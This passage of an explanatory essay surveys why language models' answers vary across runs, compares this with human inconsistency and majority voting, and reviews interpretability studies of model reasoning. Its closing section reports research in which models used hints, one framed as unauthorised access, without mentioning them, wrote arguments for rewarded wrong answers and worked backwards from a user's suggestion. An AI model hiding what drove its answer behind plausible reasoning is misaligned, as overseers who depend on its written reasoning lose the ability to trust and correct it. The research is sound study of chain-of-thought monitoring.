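A model can give contradictory answers to the same question across runs, even if each answer is internally consistent. GPT-4 did so on the Linda problem, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi counted such inconsistency as a kind of irrationality. It might also mean that the model follows no logic people would recognise, but that depends on why the answers vary and on how consistently people answer when asked the same question twice.

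### Why the answer changes

Most of the variation is there by design, because at any temperature above zero the program draws its tokens at random.

Answers still vary at a temperature of zero, when the program no longer draws at random. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this to rounding. A computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. If it rounds to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which becomes 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real models keep more digits, but they add up a huge quantity of numbers for every token.

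The order of addition can differ between two identical requests because a server handles requests from several users together, in a batch, and the software splits up long sums differently for small and large batches. The other users' text doesn't leak into the answer, but the number of requests in the batch affects the rounding. A common explanation was that a graphics processor does many sums at once and combines them in whatever order they finish, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model's computation normally gives exactly the same numbers when the server receives exactly the same set of requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem, and adopts Thinking Machines Lab's remedy, which is to fix the order of addition whatever the size of the batch. This slows the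 model down. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's tests, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

Rounding matters only when the likeliest next tokens have similar probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the token probabilities of four models instead of their text. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably when the same prompt ran alongside different requests, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved.

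A near-tie between two possible next tokens can be enough to change the rest of an answer. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". More differences appeared later in the texts. When the engineers kept the order of addition the same in every run, all 1,000 texts were identical.

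Once the runs diverge, they no longer have the same input. Here the difference was harmless, since Queens is in New York City, and 80 different texts don't necessarily express 80 different opinions about Feynman. It could matter more on the card problem. One run might begin with the question of which cards the rule mentions, which leads to the E and the 4, and another with the question of which cards could break the rule, which leads to the E and the 7. The two runs could then reach different answers even if each took the most probable token at every later step.

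Rounding is more likely to change a longer answer. If it changed one token in 500, an answer of 100 tokens would come out unchanged about 82% of the time, but an answer of 1,000 tokens only about 14%. Reasoning models write a lot before they answer, so their output is more likely to change, although two chains of reasoning can differ in wording and still reach the same result.

Answers also change when a user rewords the question or the developer replaces the model. Neither is strictly variation between runs, but someone who asks a chatbot the same thing in March and in June may not be able to tell these causes apart. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing a model can change how consistently it answers across wordings while barely changing its average score. Each model answered every question in at least five wordings with the same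 meaning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Meta's Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, had almost the same average accuracy over all the wordings. But the older model was 10 percentage points more likely to get all five wordings of a question right, and 9 points less likely to get at least one right. Switching on written reasoning had a similar effect in six Qwen3 models. Their average accuracy on MMLU fell by only 3 points, but they became more reliable on 25% of the questions and less reliable on 32%.

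### How often answers change

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, put each four-option question of a corrected version of MMLU to a dozen models ten times, at three temperatures. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. At low temperatures, small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of the questions. The untuned version of Llama 3 8B was consistent on 53% at a temperature of 0.3 and on only 11% at 1.0. Larger models were much more consistent, as the table shows for one small model and three larger ones. For questions on which a model's answers varied, the table also shows whether the most common answer was correct.

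| Model | Temperature | Consistent, right | Consistent, wrong | Varied, mostly right | Varied, mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 7% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 2% | 4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.3 | 70% | 29% | 0% | 1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0 | 69% | 29% | 1% | 2% |
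| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.0 | 77% | 10% | 6% | 7% |

Lowering the temperature made the small model much more consistent, but hardly more accurate. At both temperatures, its most common answer was wrong on 36% of the questions. At 1.0, its answers to those questions usually varied, while at 0.3 it usually gave the same wrong answer every time. Overall accuracy would not reveal this change, since it was 62% at 1.0 and 65% at 0.3.

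These models had to choose an option without reasoning first, which left little room for early differences to grow. Faghih and colleagues let three models, one of them both with and without a reasoning mode, work through 902 school-level arithmetic word problems in a total of 6,596 wordings, then repeated the whole exercise at temperature zero. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in about equal numbers, so the overall scores barely moved. The effect of rounding with sampling turned off was therefore small.

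Variation is much greater when a question has no single right answer. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) gave eight leading models 100 pieces of customer feedback and asked, for instance, for the three main problems that customers had. Each model answered each of three such questions ten times. The researchers scored how much the themes differed between two runs as

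1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂),

where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two lists and M is the number of themes they share. Two lists of five with two themes in common score 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The models' averages ranged from 0.616 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.877 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so even the most stable model replaced more than half of its list from one run to the next.

These figures depend on what counts as the same theme, which Bagal and colleagues judged with a program that compares the meanings of theme names. In a second round of runs, Fable 5 scored 0.552 by their usual standard, 0.357 by a looser one and 0.812 by a stricter one. Some of the instability may be reasonable, because if a dozen complaints are about equally common, several lists of the top three are equally good. Fable was also steadier in counting how many customers had made a complaint than in dividing the complaints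 into kinds. When the same theme appeared in two of its lists, the counts differed by only about 12%.

A further experiment by Bagal and colleagues supports this reading. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a permanent list of themes, with every piece of feedback already sorted under them. Across 1,000 pieces of feedback, its variation score fell from 0.765 to 0.104. The model was the same, so most of the variation must have come from asking it to invent new categories each time. They warn that the instability could return whenever someone rebuilds the list, and that stable answers may still be wrong.

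### People change their answers too

The comparison with people needs studies in which the same person answers the same question more than once. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call variation in one person's judgements "occasion noise". Econlib illustrates it with a baseball umpire who might see the same pitch twice and call it differently. In UNSW's interview *Daniel Kahneman on 'noise'* (2021), Kahneman points out that nobody can identify noise in a single judgement, only in a set of them. This may be why people rarely notice it in themselves.

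Experts also give different answers to the same question. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners pairs of fingerprints that they had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same person, and 90.1% of their decisions that they did not. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive" rather than the opposite conclusion. Other professions seem less consistent. Collins, in a blog post on Kahneman's work, reports that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.63. Software programmers who estimated the same project twice gave figures that differed by a median of 71%.

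People's simple choices vary as well. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024), 155 people chose between the gambles in each of 47 pairs four times. Any two choices by the same person from the same pair matched 80.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. If people chose their favourite gamble with the same probability q on every pair, two choices would match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 80.7% when q is about 0.89. A language model that gave one of two answers with 89% probability would be just as inconsistent.

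Spicer and colleagues expected that the order of the questions might be responsible, since a gamble can look better after a bad one. But repeating the same order made no difference, which suggests that most of the noise came from within the person. People also relied more on simple rules of thumb as they went on, and became more consistent without getting better at choosing the gamble with the higher average payout. Lowering the temperature of the small Llama model had a similar effect.

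People change their answers to the same question for reasons other than forgetting what they said before. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people to choose between two lotteries, repeating each question three times. When the repetitions were far apart and unannounced, 90% of participants changed their choice on at least one question, and 71% still did when they were told that the repetitions would come in a row. Participants changed their choices almost only on hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. Most of those who varied their answers said they had done it deliberately, often to spread their risk, and 29% of participants paid a small fee at least once to let a coin decide.

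Under expected utility theory, paying for the coin is a mistake. A random choice between two lotteries can't be worth more than the better one, and the fee reduces its value. In this experiment, then, people were deliberately inconsistent, and broke a rational norm by doing so.

None of these experiments gave people and models the same questions, so they can't show which of the two is more consistent. Memory also complicates the comparison, because a model starts each run with no record of the others, while a person who remembers an earlier answer can repeat it to seem consistent or change it to hedge. But the experiments do show that people commonly change their answers to the same question, so changing answers is not, alone, evidence that models reason in an alien logic.

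The variation still comes from different processes in people and models. A person who hedges has a reason for giving two answers. When a model's answers vary because of sampling, a random number generator outside the model picks the tokens, at a temperature that an engineer or user chose.

### One set of probabilities, many answers

The model in the earlier card example names "7" in about 73% of runs and "4" in the rest, though its parameters and probabilities are the same each time. Varied answers don't imply that a model has changed its rules, just as different rolls don't imply that a die has.

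Varied answers don't prove that a model reasons in an alien logic, because an engineer can remove most of the variation by setting the temperature to zero. That setting changes only how the program picks a token, not the scores computed from a given text. It can also make a model look more certain than it is. A model that prefers "7", the right card, by 51% to 49% will name it in nearly every run at temperature zero.

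A model can have a fixed set of probabilities and still use more than one method. If the model starts 60% of runs by working out which cards could break the rule, and the rest by looking for the cards the rule mentions, it is using different methods, even though its parameters are the same in every run. A person does something similar when they calculate the value of one gamble and go by instinct on the next. So varied answers may come from random slips in one method or from switching between several, and counting the answers can't show which.

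Rewording a question is more informative than repeating it, because no norm of logic or probability allows the answer to depend on which of two equivalent wordings is used. Faghih and colleagues had four models answer 402 questions, each in seven wordings, five times per wording at a temperature of 0.7. If rewording had no effect, two answers to different wordings would disagree about as often as two answers to the same wording. They disagreed more often in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test. On questions designed to tempt models into common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings.

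A little algebra turns these percentages into a statement about the model's probabilities. Suppose it answers one wording correctly with probability p and another with probability r. Two answers to the first wording disagree in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers to the second with probability 2r(1 − r). One answer to each disagrees with probability p(1 − r) + r(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

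(p − r)².

The extra disagreement is thus the square of the gap between the two probabilities. For Qwen3 8B it was 17.2 − 6.6 = 10.6 percentage points, or 0.106, whose square root is about 0.33. The chance of a right answer typically differed by about 33 percentage points between two wordings of the same question, averaged over all questions, including those where the wording made no difference. Some rewordings may have changed the meaning slightly, but people who checked a sample agreed with the automatic equivalence test on 97% to 98% of pairs.

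This departs from a rational norm, and unlike ordinary variation between runs, it can't be explained by random sampling. It is less clear whether people would do the same. Asking about frequencies instead of probabilities greatly changes how people perform on the Linda problem, though that rewording is more substantial than most of these paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues didn't test their rewordings on people.

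When the larger models that Pinhanez and colleagues tested got a question wrong, they usually repeated the same wrong answer. Random slips on a question with four options should scatter over the three wrong ones. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B was wrong on about 19% of the questions, and on almost all of these it chose the same wrong option at least nine times in ten. Such an error has a stable cause, which might be a false belief, a faulty method or a regular misreading of the question.

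It makes sense to ask whether a model reasons like a person only if it answers the same question consistently. Bard made the typical human mistake all ten times in the vowel version of the card problem, which is evidence that its reasoning resembles people's. Repeating an error that people hardly ever make would be much better evidence of a different way of reasoning than giving ten different answers.

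Variation still matters for safety, whatever it shows about logic, because a model can have a small probability of giving a dangerous answer without following strange rules. Pinhanez and colleagues note that for some questions a model must never give a particular answer, such as encouraging someone to end their life. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt in one run out of 1,000. A tester who tries the prompt ten times has a 99% chance of missing that answer, and one who tries it 1,000 times still has more than a one-in-three chance of missing it. If a million people then send the prompt, about 1,000 of them will get the dangerous answer.

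### Taking a vote

If errors vary from run to run, the obvious remedy is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of eleven independent runs is right with probability 0.6. The chance that exactly k runs are right is

C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k),

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of eleven. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives 0.753, so the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 runs it would be right about 98% of the time.

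Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already tends to give, so it lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong. If each run is right with probability 0.4, the same sum gives the majority a 0.247 probability of being right, which is worse than a single run. With 101 runs, that probability falls to about 0.02.

One run doesn't affect another, but all runs draw from the same probabilities, so the effect of voting depends on the model's accuracy on the particular question, not its average over many questions. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time overall. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote over eleven runs raises its accuracy to 75%. If its chance is 80% on half of the questions and 40% on the other half, the vote raises accuracy to 99% on the first half and lowers it to 25% on the second, for an average of 62%. If the model is always right on 60%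 of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting doesn't change its accuracy.

With more than two options, the result of a vote also depends on whether the errors are spread over several wrong answers or concentrated on one. A correct answer with a probability of 0.4 will usually win if three wrong answers have 0.2 each. If a single wrong answer has 0.6, that answer will usually win instead, and voting makes the error more likely than it would be in a single sample.

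The results of Pinhanez and colleagues show both effects. At a temperature of 1.0, 43% of the untuned Llama 3 8B's answers were right, but the right option was its most common answer, or tied for most common, on 57% of the questions. Llama 3.3 70B repeated nearly all its errors, and both figures were about 80%, so taking a vote among its answers would have improved its score very little on that test.

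People can also benefit from answering the same question more than once. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people general knowledge questions with numerical answers, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess. Averaging helped because the two guesses were partly wrong in different ways, such as one being too high and the other too low. It can't correct a mistake that both guesses share, so someone who believes a country is twice its real size will probably still be wrong however many guesses they average.

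Rewording a question can uncover a mistake that a model's answers share. Faghih and colleagues compared five answers to a single wording with one answer to each of five wordings. Varying the wording raised the chance of at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, which is useful when a program or a person can check the answers and pick the right one. It also lowered the chance that all five were right by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Repeating a single prompt therefore overstates how reliable a model will be for people who ask the same question in their own words.

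## What has been seen of the computation inside

When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, researchers can't tell from its answers alone whether the cause is a false belief or a faulty method. To distinguish such causes, they have to look at the activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer.

### Features and circuits

Anyone who has a model's parameters can record its activations, but the activations are hard to interpret. Much of the computation runs through units called neurons, and a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that represent a concept, such as Texas.

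Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second, more readable model to imitate parts of it. This replacement model has 30 million features, few of them active at any one time. To learn what a feature stands for, the researchers read passages that activate it. If the passages are all about Texas, they label the feature "Texas".

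Features strengthen or weaken one another, and researchers call a group of features that work together in this way a circuit. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses the same approach, defines the contribution of one feature to another as

contribution = activation of the first feature × strength of the connection.

Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while the "capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 1. Multiplying each activation by its connection gives contributions of 2 and 3, so the "Austin" feature receives 5. Researchers trace such contributions back from the answer to the prompt to get a diagram of the computation. They then drop the weak connections and group related features by hand.

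The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model while it processes the prompt, and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Their diagram of the model's computation showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin", which suggests the model didn't rely only on a memorised link between the two cities. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, "Texas" weakened too, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it continued with something that wasn't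 a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They then went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". If the original answer had come only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the states would not have changed it.

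This is ordinary two-step inference, and the model carried it out before it began writing its answer. It is evidence that models don't only retrieve finished answers, although both facts were presumably in the training text. The diagram also showed a shortcut that bypassed the inference, and the model used both at once. So the model may have both reasoned and remembered, even for one short sentence, as a person who knows Texas well might.

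Claude also showed signs of planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote one ending in "green". They had expected the model to choose its rhyme only at the end of the line. They found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed the plan.

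### Adding 36 and 59

The best-known example of an unfamiliar process is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Anthropic's research summary *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model uses parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. If the estimate narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

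Schools teach a different method, in which a pupil adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 and 5. Yet when asked how it had got 95, Claude described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them without this guidance.

Other models add in a way that looks even stranger. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and they propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm. For example, on a clock face with ten hours, each hour is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. This is the last digit of 6 + 9. A helix also has length, so a position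 on it can represent the size of a number too.

The model's method differs from a pupil's, but the arithmetic is the same, as it is for a pocket calculator. A pupil who forgot to carry would write 85, and so would a model whose estimate was ten too low, so the wrong answer alone wouldn't reveal the method.

It is also unclear how different this makes the models from people. People learn the school method for use on paper. In their heads, many would round 59 up to 60, add 36 and subtract 1, which also avoids carrying. Showing that Claude's process differs from human mental arithmetic would require an equally detailed description of the human process.

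### Validity and plausibility

Both people and models tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. To find the cause in models, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* investigates whether they represent "valid" and "true" in similar ways internally. It uses 1,280 syllogisms about things like labradors, dogs and cats. One valid example is "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." Ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families judged whether each argument was valid and, in a separate task, whether conclusions like "some dogs are cats" were true.

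The researchers averaged a model's activations over the arguments it classified as valid and subtracted the average over those it classified as invalid. This gave a direction in activation space from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way. Shifting the activations along the appropriate direction in some of the later layers reversed nearly all of a model's judgements.

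The researchers compared directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine between validity and truth was between 0.48 and 0.64, an angle of about 50 to 61 degrees. The cosines between validity and two other concepts, one of which was harmlessness, were between −0.17 and 0.13, so those directions were close to right angles. The overlap between validity and truth also affected the models' answers. In some layers, pushing a model towards "true" made it call invalid arguments valid, and pushing it towards "valid" made it call false statements true.

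The researchers then tried to separate the two concepts. They measured the content effect as the average of two gaps in accuracy. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B was right on every valid argument with a true conclusion, but on only 60.9% of those with a false one. Among invalid arguments, it was right on 98.0% of those with a false conclusion and 67.5% of those with a true one. The gaps are 39.1 and 30.5 points, so the content effect is

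(0.391 + 0.305) / 2 = 0.348.

They took the difference between the model's average activations in the two tasks, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it to one layer while the model judged validity. The content effect, which measures the influence of belief, fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. But Qwen2.5-32B's overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The overlap therefore seems to explain which arguments the model got wrong better than how many it got wrong.

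When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the content effect fell to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. But across the ten models, the directions for validity and truth overlapped about as much as without written reasoning, which complicates the explanation. A model can evidently represent validity and truth in similar ways and still distinguish them in its answers, and the study doesn't explain how.

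The researchers suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. People read the same kind of text, but nobody has measured a comparable angle in a human brain. Psychologists usually explain the human bias as a quick intuition that slower reasoning fails to correct. Models show less bias after written reasoning, which resembles that account in the pattern of answers, not in the process that produces them.

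### Words and their roles

Logic depends on arrangement as well as content, so the rule in the card problem doesn't mean the same as its reverse. Traditional theories of reasoning represent arrangement with symbols that occupy definite places in a structure. A language model has only lists of numbers, and it isn't obvious what in them would correspond to those places.

Adding up the numbers for each word would lose the arrangement of the words. If "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1) and the verb is left out, the sum is (4, 3) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". A list of four numbers can keep the arrangement if the first two places are for the subject and the last two are for the object. "Cats chase dogs" is then (1, 2, 3, 1), and "dogs chase cats" is (3, 1, 1, 2). This is a simple case of a tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed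 in the 1980s. In general, each word has a list of numbers f and each role has a list r. The representation multiplies every number in f by every number in r, then adds the products for all the words, place by place. A further transformation can mix the numbers so that no place visibly belongs to the subject, even though the information is still there.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models develop such a structure on their own. They found it in seven models with openly available parameters, and studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b most closely, on short problems in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. The team includes Smolensky, and McCoy also led the work on *Embers of Autoregression*.

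For each type of problem, researchers fitted a formula of Smolensky's kind to the model's activations. They then replaced the problem's activations in every layer with the formula's output and let the model answer. If the formula had missed something the model needed, the model's answers should have got worse. On the six tasks, average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. A formula that recorded which words were present but not their roles did worse on every task.

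The team also edited parts of the structure. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they changed the role of "polite" from describing the object to describing the subject, and the model behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". They also changed the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. In most cases the formula also worked for words in roles that the researchers had left out when fitting it, so it wasn't just a list of memorised combinations.

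*Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that McCoy compares this to a pointillist painting, where only dots are visible up close but a pattern emerges from further away. The pattern is approximate, since the model didn't respond correctly to every edit, as a perfect symbol system would have. The study also describes the representations but not how the model produces them or draws conclusions from them. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right, so having the premises in an orderly form evidently doesn't guarantee a sound inference.

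The headline's "like humans" goes further than the evidence. Cognitive scientists have long disputed whether human thought is made of symbols, though logicians would expect a reasoner to have symbolic structure. McCoy and colleagues raise the possibility that the brain uses the same kind of structure, and say that finding out would require brain recordings.

### Who did what to whom in the brain

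A brain-imaging study published two months later seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people while they read 108 sentences. Many of the sentences shared most of their words but not their meaning, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were, and how similar the two lists of numbers representing the sentences in a language model were. They then checked whether pairs that were similar in the brain were also similar in the model.

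On the 918 pairs of sentences that shared most of their words, five language models had an average correlation of −0.045 with the brain's language areas. The models treated sentences with swapped roles as more alike than the brain did. A method that averaged the words did worse, at −0.204. The best match, 0.070, came from a program the researchers designed to compare sentences role by role, agent with agent and recipient with recipient.

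Fodor and colleagues note that these results don't show that language models lose track of who did what. Their best program relied on GPT-4 to label the roles. When they asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were in meaning, its answers correlated at 0.838 with people's ratings, higher than any other method.

This study's findings and McCoy's can both be true because the two teams measured different things. Suppose a model represents a sentence with ten numbers. Eight represent the words it contains and are all 1. The last two represent who acted, and are (1, 0) if the cameraman did and (0, 1) if the director did. The two sentences then have a cosine similarity of 8/9, or 0.89, so they are nearly the same overall, but the last two numbers still show who acted. McCoy and colleagues looked for information of this kind, while Fodor and colleagues measured overall similarity, in most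 cases from a single list of numbers for the whole sentence. Both teams tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

A low correlation with the brain data does not by itself show that a model represents sentences in an inhuman way. A different group of people rated how similar the sentences were, and on the crucial pairs their ratings also had almost no correlation with the brain data. Fodor and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the rating task made people attend to different things. Even the best correlation, 0.070, is very small. The five models were also mostly older systems designed to summarise a sentence as a list of numbers, not current chatbots.

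Earlier comparisons had made models look more like the brain. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, describes a 2021 study in which models predicted nearly all the brain activity that could in principle be predicted, and a later reanalysis that attributed much of this success to how the data had been divided for testing. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* found that the match came mainly from word meanings. However, *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* found that individual attention heads predicted activity in particular brain regions as people listened to stories.

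Models and brains may also both represent some meanings similarly across languages. When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026) summarises a study that used multilingual models to predict brain activity in speakers of 21 languages. Predictors fitted to some of the languages also worked for others.

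All these studies compare what brains and models represent, and provide little evidence about the steps by which either reaches a conclusion. A scanner measures changes in blood flow, which Fodor and colleagues averaged over three seconds for each sentence. Researchers have at least a partial diagram of how Claude adds 36 and 59, and can test it by changing one step. They have no such diagram of a person doing the same sum, so nobody can yet say whether the model's process is alien or just unfamiliar.

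### Hours of work for each prompt

Even the diagrams of Claude leave out most of what happened. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying result for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Their replacement model also takes its attention patterns from the original, so the diagrams don't explain why Claude attended to one word and not another. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand a circuit, even for prompts of tens of words.

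Work from 2026 has some of the same limits. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* studied a model with 4 billion parameters and still relied on human experts to derive the final circuits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger diagrams don't fit well in a computer's memory. *ADAG* (2026) is meant to describe such diagrams automatically, which could save human labour. McCoy and colleagues' method needs no diagram, but the researchers have to guess first which roles the model uses. Studying GPT-OSS this way took more than 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

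Access is another obstacle. McCoy and colleagues could study only models whose parameters are public, and outside researchers can't study the computation inside the leading commercial models unless the developers let them. Those commercial models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and that text is the only evidence most people have of how a model reached its conclusion.

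## Whether the written reasoning shows the real reasoning

Written reasoning is much easier to inspect than activations. If it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, a strange rule of inference should be visible in it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that this gives safety researchers an unusual opportunity, because they can search the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They add that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed, and that the opportunity may be fragile. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning, so the public sees a summary at best.

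### What the words may be doing

If a model's written reasoning doesn't match its real reasoning, a reader may find sound logic in the text that the model never used. Whether that happens depends partly on what the text contributes to the answer.

On the card problem, a model might write that the K doesn't matter and then leave that card out because of what it wrote. In that case, changing the line would change the answer. The text might also help regardless of its meaning. Each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers, and on Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval, almost any related words might retrieve a useful solution. Or the activations may already favour E and 7 before the model writes anything, in which case the text only supports a choice already made. A single chain of thought can contain lines of all three kinds.

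*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes "reasoning tokens" from "reasoning text", which is what the same tokens mean when read as English. The tokens carry the model's progress from one round of computation to the next, and they could do this even if the way they encode that progress has little to do with their English meaning.

Written reasoning can also help a model reach its answer and still mislead readers by omitting something that influenced it. Similarly, a student may solve an exam question step by step on paper and leave out that she first saw her neighbour's answer.

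### Hints that go unmentioned

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested for omissions like the student's. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, then added a hint about the answer to the prompt. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. One attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, another placed the answer in what looked like the question's metadata, and another presented the answer as information the model had obtained through unauthorised access to the system, leaving it to decide whether to use it.

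The researchers first checked that a model had used a hint, then checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief.

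Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would also mention hints more often. The rate of mentions rose at first, by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test set-ups they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

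These experiments are good evidence that written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer, because the experimenters knew what had changed it. They don't show that three-quarters of what Claude writes is false. A hint gives the answer away, so the model has nothing left to work out, and Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning.

Anthropic researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps with its internal computation by tracing its activations. On a problem that involved the square root of 0.64, they found features for the square root of 64, which matched the written steps. On a problem that involved the cosine of a large number, the model wrote as if it had calculated the cosine, but the researchers found no sign that it had. When the user suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to find steps that would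 lead there.

Suppose the task is to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user thinks the result is 4. A model working backwards divides 4 by 5 and then writes that the cosine is 0.8. The written steps appear in the usual order and the multiplication is correct, but the reader can't tell from the text that 0.8 came from the user's 4.

### The same answer to opposite questions

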